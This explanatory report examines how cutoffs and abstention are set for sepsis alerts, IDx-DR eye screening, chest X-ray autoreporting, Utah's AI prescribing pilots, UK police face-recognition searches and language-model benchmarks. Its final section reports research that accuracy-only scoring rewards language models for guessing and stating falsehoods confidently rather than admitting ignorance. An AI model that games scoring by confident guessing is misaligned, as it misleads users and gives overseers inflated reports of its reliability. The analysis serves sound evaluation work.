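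Trials of machine-learning alerts have been smaller. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which an early warning with an automatic message to a pharmacist reduced the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients given antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%.

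Results on deaths are less consistent. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* covers one randomised study in which sepsis monitoring lowered mortality and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government, found no demonstrated effect on adult mortality, though it rated the strength of the evidence low or insufficient.

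Larger studies without randomisation are more favourable. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined the records of 718,000 patients in the English health service. After adjusting for existing trends, mortality fell significantly in two of the three hospital groups that introduced a sepsis screening tool, though one of the three tools was on paper. For Epic's original model, Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44%. They warn that staff who look harder for sepsis will also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve. No published trial has shown that the revised model reduces deaths.

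### Who regulates sepsis alerts in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors, if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Michigan researchers said that models like Epic's spread before anyone had tested them independently because of "loose federal regulations" and because hospitals could easily add the tool to their records.

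The FDA has reviewed some of Epic's rivals, including the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which sorts patients into four risk levels instead of using a single cutoff. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports that, in validation, no patients in the lowest group died in hospital, compared with 18.2% in the highest. The four levels let a hospital match its response to the risk, but the hospital still has to decide what each level should trigger. It might, for instance, send a doctor at once to patients in the highest group and ask a nurse to recheck those in the next group down.

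In May 2026, the FDA cleared a monitor made by Bayesian Health, which the company described as the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*). By then, hundreds of hospitals had been using Epic's model, which updated its scores every 15 minutes, for years. Bayesian Health used the 510(k) clearance route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but does not generally require a trial showing that patients live longer.

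Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, also gives hospitals a reason to buy tools that promise to improve sepsis care, because it requires them to report on the quality of that care. In September 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for its monitor. After the Michigan study, Singh said the original version of Epic's model was unlikely to help hospitals raise their quality scores.

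## Medical AI that acts without a doctor

A few medical AI systems make decisions themselves, unlike a sepsis alert, which leaves treatment decisions to hospital staff. Public authorities have approved these systems in two different ways. The FDA required IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease, to meet preset performance thresholds in a trial. Utah let AI systems start prescribing with physicians reviewing every case at first, and with less review as cases accumulate.

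### How IDx-DR decides and when it abstains

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. IDx-DR lets staff in an ordinary doctor's office test for it without an eye specialist. An operator takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the images are clear enough, and another then reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, and the clinic encourages the rest to test again later.

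If the photographs are poor, the operator can try up to three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try up to three more times. If the photographs are still poor, the system gives no diagnosis. Its maker, IDx, fixed the cutoff for a positive result before the trial. Clinics receive only a positive result, a negative result or no result, whereas hospitals choose their own cutoffs for sepsis alerts.

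### The trial and its pass marks

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider and more detailed images, which expert readers graded without seeing the system's answers. IDx funded the study, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

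| | Stated pass mark | Level the statistical test had to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | Below 75% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | Below 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The stated pass mark for sensitivity is less strict than it looks. The trial gave good evidence that IDx-DR catches more than 75% of cases, but it did not rule out a true sensitivity of 82%. Specificity was comfortably above even its stated pass mark.

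Abràmoff and colleagues write that the thresholds reflected expected enrolment and regulatory requirements, and that they had discussed the thresholds with the FDA. Neither their paper nor the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, explains why the sensitivity threshold was 85% and not 80% or 90%. The paper does compare the system with ophthalmologists, who caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases in three earlier studies when they examined patients' eyes directly.

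The FDA argued that some errors were tolerable because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test may catch a missed case, and because a false alarm leads only to an eye examination that guidelines already recommend every year. Most of the missed cases were also milder. IDx-DR flagged 37 of the 38 participants whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. When the readers also used a scan that reveals swelling, they identified 51 participants with sight-threatening disease, and IDx-DR flagged 47 of them.

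This reasoning depends on patients coming back, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. That low rate is also the main argument for having IDx-DR. A patient who skips examinations and then receives a false all-clear may not be tested again for years.

The FDA's rules for later devices of this type require companies to measure sensitivity and specificity but set no minimum for either.

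### Patients without a result

IDx-DR gave no result for 33 of the 852 participants whom the expert readers could grade. Ten of the 33 had the disease. The published accuracy figures leave all 33 out, but their effect on accuracy depends on what the clinic does with them:

| What happens to patients without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation leaves them out | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
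| Nobody follows them up | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 89.9% (579 of 644) |
| They all see a specialist | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |

If clinics do not follow up these patients, sensitivity falls below the 85% mark. The FDA's labelling therefore tells clinics to retest or refer them immediately, and warns that they may have sight-threatening disease. Sensitivity falls further if staff struggle with the camera. It would be about 70% in a clinic that cannot get usable photographs of 20% of its patients and does not follow them up.

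Another 40 participants had no expert grading to compare with IDx-DR's result. If the system was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity was 80.7%.

Of the 73 people left out for either reason, about 48% had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the other participants, and 47% were Black, compared with 28%. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the racial difference was not statistically significant, though a simple comparison of the two percentages makes chance an unlikely explanation. If the same pattern holds in ordinary clinics, older patients with cataracts and Black patients will more often have to make a second trip.

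### Use since approval

The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed the system LumineticsCore. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the company reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The company also accepts liability for the system's errors by contract, which is unusual.

The clearest benefit since approval is that more people get tested. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in a randomised trial called ACCESS, an autonomous AI test raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100%. This is strong evidence about attendance, but it does not show how accurate the test is in daily use.

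Positive results will probably be less reliable in many clinics than they were in the trial. There, 73% of positive results were correct, but 24% of the participants had the disease, partly because the researchers sought out people with poorly controlled diabetes. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, only about 48% of positive results will be correct.

### Reporting normal chest X-rays

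A system can also act alone only when it finds nothing wrong. It reports the scans it classes as normal and passes the rest to a radiologist. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, tested this on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialists judged 1,231 of the X-rays abnormal and 730 normal. The researchers then tried several cutoffs on a commercial AI tool:

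| Sensitivity at the cutoff | Abnormal X-rays reported as normal | Normal X-rays reported correctly | Share of all X-rays removed from radiologists' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | About 1 | 179 | 9% |
| 99.0% | About 12 | 344 | 18% |
| 98.0% | About 25 | 385 | 21% |

Loosening the cutoff from 99.9% to 99.0% spares radiologists from reading about 15 normal X-rays for each extra miss. Loosening it further to 98.0% spares them only about three for each extra miss, so that change is much harder to justify.

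The radiologists who originally reported these X-rays had missed 12.8% of the abnormal ones. The AI missed the same number at a far looser cutoff than any in the table, but 27 of its misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. A standard of "no worse than a human" therefore has to specify which errors count. At a sensitivity of 95.4% or more, the AI had no more critical misses than the radiologists.

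The share of work removed also depends on how many X-rays are normal. Most in this study were abnormal. If 90% were normal and the tool performed equally well, the 99.0% cutoff would remove about 42% of the work. The study used old scans, so it doesn't show how radiologists would perform once the easy cases were gone.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for an AI product for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In January 2026 the office announced a pilot in which a chatbot made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The chatbot verifies the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The pilot originally covered 192 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants but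 no controlled substances.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy, and then they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no thresholds for them. Another renewal pilot requires more than 98% agreement in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

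Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the company's AI produced a treatment plan that matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's co-founder was one of the authors, and the study did not test prescription renewals.

Nolla Health's acne pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further because the AI diagnoses patients and starts treatment. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

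The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a somewhat different account. Two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and the last stage involves monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that forces it to block the request or hand it over. Hard stops exclude children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, so its mistakes should usually do less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner.

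### What 100 or 500 cases can reveal

Even a perfect record leaves room for a fairly high error rate. The formula used for false alarms in emergency braking gives these limits at 95% confidence:

| Stage completed without an error | Cases reviewed | True error rate could still be about |
|---|---|---|
| Acne, approval in advance | 100 | 3% |
| Renewals, approval in advance | 250 | 1.2% |
| Acne, review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
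| Renewals, review afterwards | 1,250 | 0.24% |

An error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable for acne cream. At that rate, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would make 600 errors.

The acne AI meets Utah's target of 95% agreement if physicians disagree with it about 5 of the first 100 patients, but the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. Many disagreements will be trivial, so meeting the target is weak evidence of safety unless someone also grades how serious they are. Doctronic grades them, and the disagreements it reported early in the pilot ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

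Small samples are especially likely to miss rare dangers. A drug interaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 22% chance of appearing among 250 patients. With 192 drugs on the list, 250 patients also average only 1.3 cases per drug. Utah later partly fixed this by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

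Checking a sample afterwards is a weak way to find errors that the earlier stages missed. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one dangerous error in every 1,000. A 10% sample has about a 10% chance of including such an error each month. Reports from patients and pharmacists would probably reveal some errors sooner. In the acne pilot, a severe adverse event automatically restores full physician review.

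Agreement with a physician is also a less demanding test than the one used for IDx-DR. The expert readers in that trial had better images than the AI and didn't know its answers. A physician who approves hundreds of sensible recommendations may stop reading them closely, much as people who supervise automated cars stop watching the road. Utah could test for this by asking physicians to decide some cases before they see the AI's recommendation, or by inserting a few deliberate errors.

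The staged approach has an advantage over a single trial because it produces evidence about the patients who actually use the service, and the state can end a pilot at any time. But the number of cases in each stage should depend on how much harm an error could do, and Utah has not published a calculation that connects the two.

### Physicians' objections

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot on 20 April 2026. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they learned of the pilot only after it started.

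The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the pilot was safe because physicians still reviewed every renewal. Physician review is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about the phases in which the AI acts before a physician looks at the case. The board has since set up a working group that comments on proposals.

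A more specific objection, quoted in Drug Topics (2026), is that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants to renew lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. A remote physician who reviews the AI's decision can't measure it either, so the two could agree on every case while both missed patients whose treatment had stopped working. Doctronic replies in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI may ask patients more questions than many of them are asked now, but Utah would have to measure current practice to know.

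Other physicians accept AI prescribing in principle but want stricter requirements for approval. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania said Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). He and other experts want such systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and take examinations for years.

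It is also unclear which authority should set that test. States license medical professionals, while the FDA regulates medical devices. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, and its executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). An AI that renews blood thinners therefore needed only an agreement with a state, not the national trial that an AI for diagnosing eye disease had to pass.

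### The argument from access to care

Supporters of both kinds of system argue that the realistic alternative for many patients is no care at all. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. A patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of medicine. A shortage of doctors makes declining a case more harmful, which justifies a looser cutoff under Chow's rule for abstention.

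The benefit of wider access to testing depends on how many people who test positive then see a specialist. Suppose 100 people have retinopathy, half of them see an ophthalmologist, and the ophthalmologist catches 73% of cases. About 37 people get a diagnosis. If 80 of the 100 instead take the IDx-DR test at their regular clinic, it will flag about 70. If only half of those see a specialist, 35 get a diagnosis that can lead to treatment, slightly fewer than before. If 80% see one, 56 do.

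Renewals don't depend on a second visit in this way, so the benefit could be more direct. But using AI where doctors are scarce also means that patients in underserved areas will bear more of its errors, and they may have the most trouble finding someone to correct them.

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had no robust evidence of benefit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages, and explains that the office scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases, after establishing safety. That order protects the first patients, but it also means the state may have to decide whether to loosen oversight before it knows how many people the service has kept from running out of medicine.

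## The match score in police face recognition

British police search pictures of unknown suspects against about 19 million photos taken of people in custody. A person has to check the software's suggestions, as in the first stage of Utah's prescribing pilots. The government relies on that check to defend the system, which has a known bias. Police chiefs had reduced the bias by raising the minimum match score, but they reversed the change a month later because the higher minimum produced fewer leads.

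### How a search produces possible matches

The software extracts features from the face in the submitted picture and compares them with those of every face in the database. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The software then lists the highest-scoring faces, up to a set number, and leaves out any that score below a cutoff.

The cutoff matters most when the person is not in the database. Someone else will still have the highest score, so a search without a cutoff would nearly always return a stranger. With a cutoff, the software can return an empty list instead.

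In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that British police use. It photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. When the person was in the database and the laboratory applied no cutoff to the match score, the right face ranked first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

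The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, to measure the false positive identification rate. This is the share of such searches that return at least one face above the cutoff. At a rate of 5%, five of every 100 such searches return at least one wrong person as a possible match.

| Cutoff | Right person returned | False positive rate, all | White women | Black women | White men | Black men |
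|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% | 8.4% | 26.8% |

Real searches probably produce more false matches than the test searches, because the police database is about 100 times as large. If every extra image added the same small chance of a false match, a rate of 0.2% against 180,000 images would become about 19% against 19 million. For the same reason, police might see false matches at a setting of 0.90 even though the tests found none.

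### Why one cutoff affects groups differently

A fixed cutoff produces more false matches in groups whose members the software is worse at telling apart, because two strangers from such a group tend to get a higher score. At a cutoff of 0.80, Black women had about the same false positive rate as white women did at just over 0.70. Asian men and women also had higher rates than white people, and people under 42 had higher rates than older people.

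In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, lists the technology's design, its training data and the choice of people on a watchlist as possible sources of bias. The laboratory's database held equal numbers of images from six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. Most false matches come from the same group as the person in the picture, so a database with far more white men would give a search for a white man more chances to return a false match. The gap between groups in real searches could therefore differ from the gap in the test.

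A higher cutoff can lower the false positive rate for every group while widening the ratio between groups. At 0.70, the rate for Black women was 72%, about five times the rate for white women. At 0.80, it fell to 10% but was nearly 100 times the rate for white women. Someone who compared only the ratios would choose 0.70, which produces about seven times as many false matches for Black women.

Raising the cutoff to 0.90 removed the false matches in the test but created a different gap between racial groups. The software then returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. A missed match may help a guilty suspect and could leave the victim without an arrest.

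### The cutoff that police raised and then lowered

In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates Britain's police forces, ordered a higher cutoff that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month after forces complained, according to council documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025).

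The higher cutoff had reduced the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, the change had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". As in the rule for abstention, anyone who values getting results more will choose a lower cutoff.

The NPCC and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the cutoff now is. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings reports that, at the police setting, the software succeeds over 99% of the time when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the rate reaches 99% only at cutoffs of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that the current cutoff is in that range, where the gap between groups is large.

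### How many useful leads the police lost

The fall from 56% to 14% includes wrong matches as well as correct ones, so it does not mean that three-quarters of real leads were lost. In the laboratory, raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. Suppose the same happened in real searches, and that all 14 possible matches per 100 searches at the higher cutoff were correct. The lower cutoff would then have found about 15 correct matches, so only about one of the 42 lost matches would have been a real lead.

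The police could fairly reply that the volunteers' photographs were much clearer than a typical security camera image. Poor images lower the scores of correct matches, so a strict cutoff loses more of them. If it lost half of the correct matches, they would account for 14 of the 42 missing matches, and some of those 14 might have helped solve serious crimes.

The NPCC could have settled this by taking a sample of the searches that returned nothing at the higher cutoff, rerunning them at the lower one and following up the results. The number of suspects correctly identified would have been much better evidence than the number of possible matches.

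Newer software might also have reduced the conflict. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police database was still running a 2020 version, although Cognitec had since released several updates. An earlier upgrade in 2021 produced seven times as many correct matches in Home Office tests. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept bias. The police complaints suggest that many users believed this was true of the 2020 version.

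### What is known about officers' checks

The strongest argument for a low cutoff is that the software only makes suggestions. The Home Office explains that a trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer reviews any match the operator accepts and looks for other evidence. If these checks catch nearly every wrong match, a wrong match wastes a few minutes of staff time, while a missed match might leave a rapist free.

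But the National Physical Laboratory did not test the officers, and the Home Office gives no error rate for them. Checking a match is also difficult, because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect. The second officer knows that the first has already accepted the match, so the two checks are not independent.

Small error rates matter at this scale. Suppose 100,000 searches a year return only wrong people. If operators wrongly accept a match in 1% of these searches, they will pass 1,000 wrong names to investigators, and at 5% they will pass on 5,000. If operators are equally accurate for every group, their checks reduce the number of mistakes but don't change the ratio of mistakes between groups.

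Some evidence indicates that officers reject most of the software's suggestions. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98% of searches produced no match or intelligence lead. If the software returned possible matches in Scotland as often as in the NPCC's figures, officers must have rejected nearly all of them. The matches and leads from the remaining 2% of searches may still have been wrong.

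In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that officers had in some cases relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough other checks, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. The Home Office had requested the inspection. The police had reissued training and guidance about these checks in response to the laboratory's findings.

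Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Unless forces changed how they count, this suggests that the cutoff is no stricter than before the NPCC raised it. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that in 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the database before closing any investigation.

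### Who bears the cost of a false match

A false match harms someone whose custody photograph is in the database, because they may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The inspectors found that forces had kept photographs they should have deleted, so some of the people at risk should not have been in the database.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The inspectors found that police do not always record their use of the technology, which weakens this evidence. Nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a false match, and those questioned may never learn that their name came from a face recognition search.

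Black women bear a disproportionate share of this risk. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false match if the people in the submitted pictures had the same demographic mix as those police arrest. Black women made up 1% of arrests but 9% of the top false matches at a cutoff of 0.70, while white men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of false matches. The laboratory said that the choice of whose pictures to search can affect how false matches are distributed more than the algorithm does.

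Police forces benefit directly from extra leads and lose some of the hours wasted on false ones, but they are not harmed when someone is wrongly suspected. The NPCC changed the cutoff twice without telling the public. The ICO learned of the bias only the week before the laboratory's report came out, more than a year after police chiefs did. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

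### Live cameras and their published cutoff

Police have been more open about live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use software from the Japanese company NEC with a published cutoff of 0.6. Different algorithms score faces on different scales, so this cutoff is not necessarily looser than the 0.80 used on the national database.

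The reason for 0.6 is also public. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory (2023) found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at that setting. Computer Weekly reported that, with a watchlist of 10,000 images, the software would wrongly match about one passer-by in 6,000.

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and that they led to 962 arrests. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, or about one in 330,000. This is far below the laboratory's figure, possibly because people walking past a camera produce lower scores than volunteers posing for one. If so, the cameras also miss more of the people on the watchlist, and a count of alerts doesn't include those misses.

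Even a rare error can be serious for the person stopped. Live face recognition cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, and he says police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He took the Metropolitan Police to court.

A 2020 court ruling may explain why the evidence for live cameras is better than the evidence for database searches. The Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's use of face recognition had breached privacy, data protection and equality laws. Forces stopped using live cameras for nearly two years, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, and the Metropolitan Police obtained funding for the laboratory tests in 2021. Searches of the national database continued during that time. They rose from 3,360 in 2014 to nearly 20,000 in 2021, but the Home Office did not commission independent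 tests of the search software until late 2023.

### A new algorithm and a promised law

In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm for the national database and would begin operational tests early in 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026), it said that forces can start using the algorithm in 2027.

The announcement also describes the new algorithm as "without bias". The Home Office had earlier said, more carefully, that police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". That claim applies only at certain settings, and forces could again ask for a looser one if the approved setting returns too few matches. High overall accuracy does not guarantee equal treatment either. CaraComp cites research finding that the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive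 rate for West African women over 65 that was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

The government plans a law requiring independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. To be effective, the law would have to tie each test to the cutoff police use. The current software produced no false matches for any group at 0.90, but at 0.80 the false match rates for Black and white women differed nearly a hundredfold, so it could pass or fail depending on the cutoff. A force that lowered its cutoff after a test would need to have the software tested again.

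William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but wanted more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who will judge whether a particular use of the technology is effective and acceptable, and how national technical standards will emerge. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

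## When language models answer, abstain or ask for approval

British police chiefs could change the cutoff for face searches with a single order, but nobody has that much control over when a language model answers a question and when it says "I don't know". Developers influence this through training, and users through their instructions. Benchmark designers influence it through the way they award points on the standard tests for comparing models. When a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks such as sending emails or editing files, someone also has to decide which actions need a person's approval.

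### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that the benchmarks used to test them encourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance has none.

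The research paper behind that article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), proves that under such scoring "I don't know" is never the best response, however unsure the model is. It traces the wrong guesses to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that recur constantly in that text, but a particular birthday may appear only once. Under simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training can teach it to decline such questions, but developers who choose between versions by benchmark scores have a reason to keep the one that guesses.

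OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three rows apply different penalties to its figures:

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if it costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if it costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

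o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Its score stays higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 points.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper in *Nature*, repeated the comparison. GPT-5-mini got 16% right and o4-mini, the older model, got 21%. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 22% right and o4-mini 20%, which showed that o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing more often.

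### A penalty that sets the cutoff

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p) × L points from answering. This is more than 0 when

p > L / (1 + L).

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the benchmark author sets L / (1 + L) equal to t and solves for L, which gives

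L = t / (1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for a cutoff of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% cutoff, which the *Nature* version corrects. The formula is Chow's rule for abstention, with points in place of losses.

Exams have long used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a single model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They would apply penalties to existing popular benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when many other tests reward guessing.

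Researchers tried the first proposal on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If it judged that they didn't, the researchers counted the question as declined.

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty mentioned | Accuracy with the agreement check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Score with the agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
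| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Adding the check would lower a developer's advertised score by 3 to 13 points if that score is accuracy, but raise it by 3 to 12 points if it is the penalized score.

The researchers also report that when the question states that errors are free, the model scores higher by picking the better of two answers than by giving only one. The model never declined in that test, so the gain came from the second attempt. A model that declines more often will still usually score lower on plain accuracy.

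Errors in the answer key limit how large a penalty for wrong answers can usefully be. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are ambiguous or otherwise faulty. If the key marks a perfect model wrong on 3% of questions, the model scores 0.97 with no penalty but 0.70 with a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer.

### How recent models score when errors cost points

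The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which implies that a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

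When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Its hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model fails to get right on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Together with accuracy, this gives approximate results for three models:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score | Score if an error cost 3 points |
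|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | −50 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | −109 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku scores higher than GPT-5 despite getting fewer than half as many questions right. With a penalty of 3, Haiku would also beat Grok 4 if all three models gave the same answers. The benchmark's author therefore partly decides which model looks best by choosing the penalty.

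Scores rose quickly in 2026. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Fable 5.1 got 67% of questions right, so a score of 43 means it got about 24% wrong. It gave a wrong answer to nearly three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right. That rate is between those of Grok 4 and GPT-5 a year earlier, so its higher score came mainly from answering more questions correctly.

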